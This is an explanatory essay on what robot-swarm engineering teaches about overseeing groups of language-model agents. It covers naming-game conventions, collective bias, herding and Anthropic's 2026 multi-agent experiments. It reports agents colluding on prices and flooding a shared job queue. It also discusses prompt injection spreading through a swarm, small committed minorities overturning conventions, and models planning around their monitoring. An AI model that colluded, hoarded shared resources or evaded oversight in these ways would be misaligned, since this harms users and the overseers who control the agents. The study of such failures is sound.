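# Lessons from robot swarms for overseeing populations of AI agents

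## What robot swarms and populations of AI agents have in common

A robot swarm is a group of fairly simple robots that coordinate through local sensing and short-range messages, with no central controller. Engineers have studied swarms for about twenty years, often for use in search and rescue or environmental monitoring, and have learned much about how they go wrong and what a person outside the group can do about it. That experience now interests companies and researchers who run large numbers of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model. These agents read one another's messages, files and web pages, and like the robots, they can act together in ways that nobody programmed into any one of them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation organised themselves into a group. Whether the swarm engineers' methods would help with agents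 depends on how similar the two kinds of group are.

### Swarms, local rules and traces

Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, defined the field as the study of how to design many relatively simple physical machines so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from their local interactions with one another and their surroundings. Later papers still cite this definition. Şahin worried that the label would be applied to work it did not fit, and so added five criteria. The robots should be autonomous and able to act physically on the world, which rules out networks of fixed sensors. There should be many of them, or the method should at least promise to work for many; Şahin thought most people would accept 10 to 20 as a swarm. They should fall into a few large groups of identical robots, so a robot football team mostly does not qualify, because its players are given different roles from outside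 before the match. Each robot should be unable to do the task alone, or bad at it. Each should also sense and communicate only over a short distance.

Two details of the criteria matter for language models. "Unable" is relative to the task, so a robot with very complex hardware and software can still belong to a swarm if the job is too big for it. A common program can also be loaded through a channel that reaches every robot at once, as long as the robots do not coordinate through it. Şahin offered all five criteria as measures of how swarm-like a group is.

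A local rule specifies how a member of a group responds to what it senses or reads nearby. The standard example is Boids, a flocking simulation that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each simulated bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, moves towards the average position of the neighbours it can see, and matches their average velocity. When enough birds follow these rules, they form a flock. The flock is an emergent behaviour, meaning a group pattern that isn't written into any member's rules.

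Şahin describes starving amoebae that gather into a slime mould, typically 10,000 to 100,000 cells at a time. A cell that meets a pulse of a certain chemical releases a larger pulse of its own, and the resulting waves draw in other cells. Getting even tens of robots to gather by sound or light had proved very difficult. Şahin suspected that chemical signals work better because they last longer in the environment.

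Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment, and ants are the usual example. *Swarm Intelligence in Optimization and Robotics* (2015) describes how ants first wander at random, dropping small amounts of a scent called pheromone. An ant that finds food carries some home and may lay more pheromone if the find was good. Other ants prefer paths with more pheromone, so the trail leads them to the food without any direct signals between ants.

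### Agents, teams and strangers

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads text and writes out an action, such as a web search or a change to a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input. An agent population is any set of agents that can affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together.

Many such populations are teams designed by a developer, who gives the agents roles, appoints one as manager and decides who passes messages to whom. *Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists roles, managers, routes and conversation graphs as the usual means of organising agents. By Şahin's criteria, these teams are similar to the robot footballers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems of a few complex agents from swarms of many simple ones, in which behaviour emerges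 at a scale beyond the agents' own reasoning.

Other agents merely share an environment. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs an episode in which agents coordinated through a third party's wiki, though no one had intended it. A small experiment in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* shows that stigmergy through text can arise in a very simple setup. Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents a shared text store and told each to explore and play. The agents kept no memory from one cycle to the next. They could send messages and write to the store, but the software garbled old entries letter by letter and deleted them after about 16 cycles. Over ten runs of 100 cycles, the agents divided up roles and set up protocols for working together, and names and words they had invented stayed in use long after the original entries were gone.

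The agents did have some cues for coordinating, though. One tool's description mentioned other agents "you can collaborate with". In nearly every run, the agents also came to name entries by cycle number, and Jones and Hauert presume that they took this from the prompt, which told each agent the current cycle number. If so, part of the apparent agreement in these runs came from text that all the agents had read.

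### The two side by side

*Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2018) simulates a typical swarm robot, the marXbot, which runs on two wheels, measures 17 cm across, detects neighbours up to about a metre away and moves at about 5 cm a second. In *LLM2Swarm*, which combines the two fields, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024) ran a very small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer that a swarm robot could carry. The model produced 10 to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.

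| | Robot swarm | Agent population |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A short program, usually the same on every robot | Model weights plus a prompt, to which every message adds |
| Channel | Radio or light, within range | Text, files and web pages, at any distance |
| Memory | A few stored values | The text in the model's input, plus any files it can reopen |
| Speed | Quick decisions, slow movement | About a second for a short reply; actions take effect at the speed of software |
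| Possible actions | What the body permits: move, turn, grip, signal | What the tools permit: write and run code, edit files, contact people and other agents |
| Copying itself | A robot can pass on a program but cannot make another robot | Possible where an agent can start new runs of its model |
| Reasoning about overseers | None; the program has no concept of an operator | Possible; a model can read about its monitoring and plan around it |

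The row on rules does not show a large difference in how messages affect robots and agents. A message from one robot changes a value inside its neighbour's program but not the program itself. A message to an agent enters the same stream of text as the agent's instructions, so the model may treat it as an instruction. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in text that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection.

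Agents can also be more alike than robots are. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) describes language-model swarms that draw several nearly independent judgments from a single model by relying on randomness in its word choice. These swarms meet Şahin's criterion of identical members about as well as any swarm could, and every member shares the model's blind spots.

Classical swarm robotics has no counterpart for the last two rows. Its engineers never had to ask whether a robot would behave differently because someone was watching. Its robots also had no chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act and that a monitor can read.

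### Tests of whether language models can swarm

The word "swarm" has spread to products. OpenAI used it to name a software framework for coordinating agents. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) examines whether the name fits. It replaces the coded rules in two classic swarm algorithms with calls to a language model.

The Boids experiment used three birds, five time steps and 30 trials. At every step, each bird sent the language model three prompts, one per rule, and got back a small change of direction. The trials took 1,350 prompts in total. The coded version finished all 30 trials in 3.53 seconds, while the language-model version took 1,054 seconds, roughly 300 times as long. The language-model version also flocked worse, with lower scores for keeping together and for keeping apart, and its results varied more between trials.

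The second algorithm, ant colony optimisation, finds short paths by imitating pheromone trails. Simulated ants choose between a short and a long route, favouring routes that are shorter or carry more pheromone. They add pheromone to the route they took, and some of the pheromone evaporates each round. The language model did better here. Over 18 rounds, its share of short-route choices rose from 52% in the early phase to 100% in the late one, while the coded ants' share rose from 61% to 73%. The language model took 1,618 seconds, compared with 10 for the code. That ratio understates the code's speed advantage, because running the coded version for 500 rounds instead of 18 added only a quarter of a second, and by round 200 the coded ants were taking the short route about 98% of the time.

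The prompt also helps explain the better choices. It specified the current round, the total number of rounds, and whether the model should explore or settle on the better path at that point. With an earlier prompt that lacked this guidance, the model did not explore at all. Ants have no such schedule, and giving one to every member of a group closely resembles central control.

Rahman and colleagues credit the framework with local interaction, decentralisation and emergence, which seems generous, and fault it on scalability. In their set-up, each language-model agent is a single rule rather than a whole bird or ant, and the software calls it afresh each time. The experiment therefore mostly measures the overhead of having a language model do simple arithmetic. That overhead is a good reason to keep language models out of a drone's collision avoidance, but it has little bearing on a few hundred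 agents working on the same code base, where the job itself is reading and writing text.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, came closer to Şahin's criteria. In their test, SwarmBench, each agent is a separate instance of a language model and moves one piece on a grid. It sees the five-by-five block of squares around it, keeps a record of its last five rounds, and may broadcast an anonymous message of up to 120 characters to agents nearby. Thirteen models played five tasks, five runs each, with no training for the purpose. The detailed results give these average scores:

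| Task | What earns points | Highest average | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Each time agents and walls block all four sides of a faster prey | 9.6 (o4-mini) | 0.6 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Synchronization | Each time all agents switch together to the opposite of the last shared state | 12.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.2 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Foraging | Each piece of food brought to the nest | 5.8 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0 (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B) |
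| Flocking | Progress towards a target formation | 17.8 (o4-mini) | 3.6 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Transport | Pushing a heavy block out of the exit and escaping, with more points for speed | 7.7 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0 (DeepSeek-R1) |

The points mean different things in different tasks, so a total would not be very informative. The Transport row needs particular caution because Ruan and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero on this task, with an irregularly shaped block. That contradicts the detailed scores, but the two sets of numbers may come from blocks of different difficulty. Luck also affected the scores. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 12.6 in Synchronization is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 9.6.

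How the groups failed is more informative than how they ranked. Some agents clustered and talked among themselves while the rest of the group learned nothing. Others crowded around the food and blocked each other's way. Adding members helped in Transport, where pushing force adds up, and hurt in Foraging; in Pursuit, groups of 12 did better than groups of 8 or 16. In several tasks, the messages an agent had received predicted its next move better than what it saw on the grid did, yet the content of messages was only weakly related to how well the group performed.

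SwarmBench is still not a pure test of local coordination, since every prompt includes the agent's position on the whole map and the current score. The models it tested also date from early 2025 or before. Zou and colleagues have since improved coordination by training one local rule that every agent shares, with no roles, no manager, and no information about the group's size. On Silo-Bench, where agents must combine information that each holds privately, groups of 64 agents using this rule succeeded 58.2% of the time, while groups with fixed rules or short-lived messages succeeded about 15% of the time. More interaction alone did not close the gap. The learned rule also worked on SwarmBench's spatial tasks.

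Language models can form swarms in a fairly strict sense when trained to, but in 2025 they did it poorly without that training. The poor scores aren't reassuring, because surrounding a prey on a grid while seeing only a small part of it is an awkward task for a language model. Jones and Hauert's agents, by contrast, coordinated through written text with no training for it.

### Language models inside the robots

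The distinction between robot swarms and populations of AI agents may not last. *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) describes two ways to combine robot swarms with foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on very broad data. Language models are the most common kind. As a designer, the model writes the code that each robot runs, and it can do this before or during the mission. As an operator, the model is part of the robot's control loop. It receives sensor readings and messages from other robots in its prompt, and its reply selects what the robot does next. The article is a forecast and a research programme, with no new experiments.

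Designers face the micro–macro link problem, an old difficulty in the field. They want a certain behaviour from the group but can only program individuals, and foundation models have not been specifically trained to translate one into the other. Strobel and colleagues therefore want the generated code checked for syntax, then for the group behaviour it produces, then for security holes. A model that understands video might do the second check by watching a simulated swarm. When they tried this in 2024, ChatGPT-4o watched robots wandering at random and judged that they were flocking successfully. Newer models may well do better, but their judgements would still need to be checked.

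With operators, the problems shift to the messages. Prompts grow longer as a robot meets more neighbours. A swarm that splits into two halves may rejoin with incompatible accounts of what has happened. A compromised robot might reprogram the others by prompt injection, and at worst, according to the article, people could lose control of the swarm. The article's proposed safeguards include a fixed list of permitted commands, human supervision or automatic anomaly detection, several models per robot, and a sandbox, which is a software barrier that blocks the model's access to certain parts of the machine. The sandbox should, for example, prevent the model from disabling the communication system. Designers of classical swarms didn't need to guard against that, because a short program does only what it was written to do.

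### What an analogy must show

A similarity between two systems can suggest a safeguard without showing that the safeguard works. The 2018 work on fault diagnosis based its design on the vertebrate immune system. It matched detecting a fault, diagnosing it and recovering to the way the body recognises something abnormal, decides and acts. The evidence for the design came from simulated robots with broken motors and sensors.

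Anyone who borrows an oversight method from robot swarms has to show that the failure has the same cause in robots and AI agents, and that the intervention that acts on this cause in robots is also possible and effective in agents.

Different causes can produce the same group behaviour, which makes them easy to confuse. When every member of a group makes the same choice, it may be a convention, an arbitrary choice that members keep because the others keep it. If the group tends towards one option although its members show no preference when tested alone, it has a collective bias. The members may also be herding, that is, doing something because others do it. Or they may be copies of one model that would have made the same choice without any contact, in which case cutting the contact between them will not help. Similarly, a widespread error may be a cascading error, in which others adopt one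 member's mistake and pass it on, or it may be the same mistake made separately by many members. Partial failure is a different problem, in which a member cannot do its task but can still influence the rest. It has cast doubt on the old claim that swarms are naturally robust.

Overseers have fewer tools to choose from. Population-level monitoring measures the state of the group as a whole as well as that of its individual members. An interaction limit is a rule about who may contact whom, how often, through what channel and with what effect. A group stop, often called a kill switch, halts all members, or enough of them to end what they are doing together.

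Evaporation, a simple limit on interaction, may work less well for AI agents than for swarms, even when both have the problem it is meant to solve. In ant colony optimisation, old trails attract followers, and evaporation keeps the ants from settling too early on a poor path. Agents using Jones and Hauert's shared store also followed what earlier agents had written, and the text decayed. But an ant renews a trail only by walking it, so an unused path fades. An agent can copy an old entry into a new one without checking whether it is still useful, which restarts the decay. Zou and colleagues had to build the limit into their software, so that an agent that passes a message on cannot strengthen it and every relay shortens the time the message has left.

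## Agreeing on a convention: language models in a naming game and robots choosing a site

A convention is one of the simplest patterns a group can form. Any option would do, so researchers can study how a group settles on one without first deciding what a good outcome is. Conventions also appear in real agent populations, as the words HOLD and VETO did in the July 2026 incident. Swarm engineers work on a similar problem, in which robots must agree on one of several sites, and they can often work out on paper how the swarm will decide. Researchers have had to find out by experiment how groups of language models do.

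### The naming game

In the naming game, members of a group meet in pairs, and each pair tries to say the same name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025; preprint 2024) ran it with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*.

The standard group has 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, the software picks two agents at random, shows each the same ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, and asks each to choose one. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists its last five games, with its own choice, its partner's choice and the points. An agent has no history at the start, so its first choice is a guess.

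The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a larger group or a change of partner. Agreement across the group earns nothing extra. An agent that has just matched on J may next meet one that has just matched on X, and unless agents sometimes switch to a partner's choice, the group will never agree.

The four models were Llama 2, from 2023, and Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Groups of each model settled on a single letter. Three of the models took about 15 population rounds (an agent gets a turn or two per round on average), and Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24.

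These models are now old, and the experiment did not let them write out their reasoning before answering. The required format put the letter before any explanation, and the software capped replies at six tokens. Agents in use today often write out their reasoning before they act.

### A bias that no single agent shows

Some letters won far more often than others, although each should win about equally often if they were interchangeable. One possible reason is that every copy of the model starts out preferring the same letter. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, for example, they overwhelmingly opened with A and their groups always settled on it, so contact between the agents explains little of that result.

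To separate the two effects, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the pool of names to Q and M. They asked each model for its opening choice thousands of times, with no history, and found no statistically significant preference in any of the four models. They then ran 40 games with groups of each model.

| Model | Opening choices of M, tested alone | Group runs that ended on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
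| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Llama 3 shows the clearest collective bias. Tested alone, it chose M slightly less often than Q, yet groups settled on M in every run. The evidence for Claude is weak, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The effect also depends on the names. Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y and Alice over Bob, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which is close to chance.

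### Three rounds by hand

Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured how Llama 3.1 responds to each short history, which shows how the bias develops. The model repeats the winning letter at least 99% of the time after a match and nearly always switches to its partner's letter after a mismatch.

Suppose there are four agents. In round one, agent 1 plays Q against agent 2's M, and agent 3 plays M against agent 4's Q. Both pairs fail, so all four agents switch. In round two, agents 1 and 4 play M, and agents 2 and 3 play Q. The software happens to pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, so both pairs fail again.

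Every agent has now seen two Qs and two Ms and has lost 100 points. In round three, agents 1 and 4, which played Q and then M, choose M 55% of the time, while agents 2 and 3, which played M and then Q, choose it 85% of the time. If Llama 3.1 treated the letters alike, the round would on average split evenly. The chance that all four agents play M is about 22%, compared with about 0.5% for Q.

After a match followed by a mismatch, agents are also slightly more likely to keep M than Q. An agent that has matched on M and then meets a Q stays with M 16% of the time, compared with 6% for Q in the reverse case. Across the common histories, M's share in the third game is 56%. That lead is modest, but each extra M makes the next match on M more likely, and agents rarely abandon a letter that has just matched.

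A tester who checked only the model's first and second choices would have seen no bias. Training the model to follow instructions does not seem to cause the bias. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training, choosing between two random strings, showed no preference on its first choice but picked one of the strings 63% of the time on its second.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a group holds to its convention. They started groups with histories full of matches on one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always play the other letter. They looked for the smallest minority that switched everyone to that letter.

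| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

In laboratory experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%, and Claude's is close to that. The other models' tipping points vary widely around that figure. One stubborn agent in 48 could move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, and Llama 3.1 groups left Q on their own. Llama 2 groups kept M until a two-thirds majority of the agents opposed it.

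The numbers are approximate, since the Llama 3 figures rest on three runs per condition and the others on ten. For most models the minority also had only 30 population rounds to succeed, so a smaller minority might win with more time. The difference between the columns matters more, because an attacker who controls a few agents will find some conventions much easier to overturn than others, even when every agent currently follows them.

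### Whether the models already knew the game

Descriptions of coordination games are common in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agents might be reproducing a result from that data. They gave the game's rules to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a choice that had worked. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also objected to a rule in the simulation code that limits an agent's options to the last matched name, because the rule itself makes later matches more likely.

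In their *Reply* to that paper, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) pointed out that sticking to the first successful name helps a pair but can block agreement in a group, because different pairs succeed with different names. When they asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, every answer was one opponent. A memorised script also does not explain why a committed minority can overturn a working convention, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandon Q by themselves.

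The reply is convincing about collective bias, because no textbook account of the game would predict it. It is less convincing about agreement itself, since knowing that repetition is rewarded probably helps the agents converge. Such knowledge matters a great deal to anyone using the agents as stand-ins for people, but less to an overseer, who has to deal with the group's convention regardless of where the agents learned to form one.

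*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) adds a more practical warning. It tested twelve newer and older open-weight models in a similar game, again in groups of 24 with ten names. At first, every agent received the names in the same order, and the software replaced any reply it could not read with the first name on the list. The agents seemed to agree with hardly any negotiation. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with random names, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer did so reliably.

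Much of the original speed therefore came from the agents being alike and reading the same list. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their letters from the start, so their result still holds. Bin Tareaf also found that small changes in wording or layout can matter. One model stopped forming conventions when the character it was to play was described in a table instead of a sentence.

### What changes with the size of the group

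In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) asked whether results from a test on 24 agents would hold for 1,000. They used pairs of socially loaded words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B.

Interaction between agents sometimes strengthened a model's existing preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a new one. A single Llama 3.1 agent tended to choose "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to choose "gay". When the options were "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although the four models had started with nearly identical preferences.

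Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" was 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and effectively 100% with 1,000. A few chance early matches can lead a small group to settle on either word, but their effect averages out in a large group, where the slight bias in the agents' responses determines the outcome. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

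*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2026, seems to report the opposite, that large groups often failed to agree at all. But the setup was different. Each agent in turn read a list of everyone else's current opinion, one of two meaningless letters, and replied with the letter it supported. The agents had no memory, earned no points and did not meet in pairs.

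The chance that an agent picks a given letter closely followed a single formula for nearly all ten models:

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is that letter's lead, meaning its share of the group minus the other letter's. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of the group supports the letter k, m is 0.2. With β at 1, an agent then picks k about 60% of the time, which leaves the split as it was. With β at 2, it picks k 69% of the time, and the majority grows.

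A growing majority is not enough for full agreement, because a few agents will always choose at random. The group reaches full agreement quickly only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the list grew longer. The largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested.

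De Marzo and colleagues link these limits to general ability, as measured by a broad test of knowledge. The trend appears across the models whose limits they estimated, but it predicts individual models' limits poorly. GPT-4 Turbo's limit was about twelve times that of GPT-4o, although the versions tested came out about a month apart. The GPT-4 Turbo measurement at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

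Together, the two studies show that making a group larger can prevent agreement when agents read everyone's opinion, but can make one particular agreement almost certain when agents meet in pairs, so no simple rule about group size holds.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote. Researchers could use it to look for conventions outside the laboratory. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns seen in human forums, such as how activity and popularity are distributed. Whether the agents share any conventions cannot be inferred from these patterns.

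The studies disagree on that narrower question. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reported that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on norms specific to their communities and enforced those norms on others. According to The Decoder, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the agents it studied did not learn from one another and that upvotes and comments had no measurable effect on their behaviour.

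Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, traced how phrases of two to five words spread among 90,704 agents. They identified 10,323 cascades, but classed only six as spreading a behaviour. Nearly all the rest spread memes or other bits of text. Each further exposure to a phrase added less to the chance that an agent would adopt it. About 93.5% of the agents were in a barely active periphery, so most agents had little chance to influence others.

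Their method counts a phrase as spreading once two agents have used it, but two copies of one model could easily produce the same phrase without contact. The data do not include which model each agent runs on. Nobody has tested these agents alone, as Flint Ashery and colleagues tested theirs, and people may also have influenced some of the posts. Shared norms on Moltbook could therefore be conventions, herding or the common habits of a few widely used models. The pairwise experiments make conventions at that scale plausible, but the Moltbook studies have not established that they exist.

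### Robots that choose a site

In *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network*, Trianni, De Simone and colleagues (2016) adapted the naming game for Kilobots, small, cheap robots that exchange short infrared messages with their neighbours. From time to time, each robot broadcasts a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. A robot that hears a new word adds it to its list, but if the word is already there, the robot deletes all the others. The controller takes about 200 lines of code.

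Because the rule is known, much of the group's behaviour can be worked out from geometry. The average number of robots within range is πNd²/L², where N is the number of robots, d the range and L the side of the square arena. With a range of 10 cm in a one-metre square, each robot in a swarm of 32 has one neighbour on average. At about 143 robots, most of the swarm forms one connected network. Below that size, the speed of agreement depends heavily on how the robots move, and above it mainly on how often they broadcast.

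The abstract model's predictions are not perfect. It treats robots as points, whereas simulated robots with bodies bumped into walls and each other, formed clumps and usually took longer to agree. But the engineers knew what the model had left out and could add it.

In the naming game all words are equally good, whereas a swarm looking for a nest needs to find the better site. Valentini, Ferrante, Hamann and Dorigo studied this problem in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (2016). Each robot stores one of two sites as its current choice. It visits that site to measure its quality, then returns and broadcasts its choice to its neighbours before choosing again. Robots broadcast the better site for longer, so no robot has to compare the two.

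The outcome depends on the rule a robot uses to update its choice. Under the voter rule, it copies one neighbour picked at random. Under the majority rule, it adopts the most common choice among several neighbours and itself. The majority rule is faster but less accurate than the voter rule.

Let x be the share of robots that currently choose site A, and let a and b be the qualities of sites A and B. To keep the equation short, ignore the time spent on visits and assume that any robot may meet any other. A robot broadcasts for a time proportional to quality, so those that choose A reconsider at a rate of 1/a and those that choose B at a rate of 1/b. Under the voter rule, the share changes as follows:

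dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1/b − 1/a)

If A is better, the right-hand side is positive for every x between 0 and 1. In a large swarm, even a small group of supporters will eventually win everyone over. Under a majority rule that counts the robot itself and two neighbours, the equation becomes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x/b − (1 − x)/a]

Under the majority rule, A gains ground only if its share is above b/(a + b). If A is twice as good as B, that threshold is one-third, and a swarm that starts below it will settle on the worse site. But the majority rule is faster. Starting from an even split, it brings 99% of the swarm to A in about 6.7 time units, compared with 9.2 for the voter rule. One unit is the time a robot spends broadcasting for site B.

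An engineer can therefore choose between speed and accuracy before building any robots. Valentini and colleagues' full equations are derived from the program in the same way, but also include the robots that are away visiting a site.

De Marzo's majority force, β, describes a similar range of behaviour in language models. A model with β near 1 acts much like a robot under the voter rule when opinion is almost evenly split, and one with a higher β acts more like a robot under the majority rule. Nobody chose the value of β, whereas a designer chooses the robot's rule.

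### Rules that people write and rules that they measure

A group equation can also describe language models. Flint and colleagues derived one for their naming game after measuring each model's local rule. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. For each history, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the two words. Simulations that used the resulting table in place of the model closely reproduced the behaviour of groups of live models. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses such tables to simulate populations for up to 100,000 rounds, because calling a live model for every choice would cost too much.

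For very large groups, the table leads to this equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose history is k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with history i ends up with history k after meeting an agent with history j. The double sum adds all the meetings that produce history k, and the term −xₖ removes the agents that move on from it. Solving the equation shows which agreements are stable. For Llama 3.1 with the words "less" and "more", neither agreement was stable, and large simulated groups did stay mixed.

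Someone who knows the local rule can often calculate what the group will do, whether it is a robot swarm or a group of language models. A robot's designer knows the rule because somebody wrote it, and it stays the same until somebody changes the program. Researchers have to extract a language model's rule by testing, and their table holds only for that model, that prompt and those words. A new model needs a new table, as the opposite outcomes for "her" and "his" show.

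The method also quickly becomes impractical. With ten names instead of two, the same five-game memory allows about ten billion histories. An agent that reads emails, code and messages from other agents has far too many possible histories to list, so its overseers have to run the group at the size they intend to use and measure what it does.

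## Herding: Anthropic's 2026 experiments with groups of Claude agents

Uniformity is harmless when a group of agents settles on the letter M, but it can do damage when agents share a server, compete in a market or have to judge a question of fact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents, all running on the company's Claude models, in such situations. Some of the experiments are little more than anecdotes, and the agents' behaviour probably had more varied causes than it appears to.

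### What the agents did

In one experiment, agents had to build a text-based fantasy game together. Programmers who share a code base usually work on branches, separate lines of the code that they name themselves and merge later. In an early version of the experiment, agents running on the same model came online at once, and 18 of the 30 named a branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a swarm to work together and each create something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which computes images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

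In other experiments, the agents' sameness caused problems. Agents managed jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the system with background programs that polled the queue 30 times a second. One run recorded 2.4 million job requests and only 117 accepted jobs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting no matter what the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, because a partner can retaliate later. The Claude agents played a repeated version in which they could communicate. They all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

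The pricing experiment used a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price alone. In the textbook version, they undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Anthropic gave three to eight agents identical wholesale prices and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on price floors by round three. Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

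The most detailed results come from a hidden-profile task, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice and the decisive facts are split among the members. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same three good things about A, and each knows a different good thing about B. Each agent sees A ahead by three to one, but when all their facts are combined, B is ahead by four to three.

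Anthropic's groups of four agents discussed such a choice and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. A majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 agents, and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents voted by coin toss, a majority would choose the better option 31% of the time, since a tie does not count, so the other models' groups did little better than chance at best.

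### Three causes that look alike from outside

Agents in a group may act alike because they share a model, a prompt or the documents they read. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, for example, studies trading agents that retrieve overlapping sets of documents.

Members may also copy one another. An experimenter can test for this by changing what an agent sees of the others and keeping everything else the same. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated nine models with 100 pairs of opinions and found that each agent's tendency to follow the majority competes with its built-in leaning.

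An information cascade is a special case of copying in which each member has good reason to ignore its own evidence. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) defines it as a situation in which an agent's action does not depend on its private signal. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) explains how a cascade begins.

Suppose that agents decide one at a time whether A or B is correct. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can see earlier answers but not earlier clues. The first agent follows its clue. The second does too, because even if its clue contradicts the first answer, the evidence is tied, and agents break ties by trusting their own clue. If both answer A, the third agent can infer that both had clues for A. Even if its own clue favours B, A is still 70% likely to be correct, so it answers A. Because it would answer A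 whatever its clue, later agents learn nothing about its clue from its answer. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third, and it and every later agent answer A.

The first two clues are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, the count is tied and the process starts again. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, no matter how many agents join. If 45 agents each reported their own clue and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

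A rational cascade should break once members can see each other's evidence as well as their answers. Habitual copying might not.

### Which cause fits which experiment

| Experiment | Likeliest cause | A comparison that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Branch names | Built alike | Agents that cannot see one another's branches |
| Story titles | Built alike | Agents writing alone, to see whether contact adds anything |
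| "Something impressive" | Undecided between likeness and copying | The same request to isolated agents |
| Job queue | Built alike, with the same incentive | A queue shared by different models |
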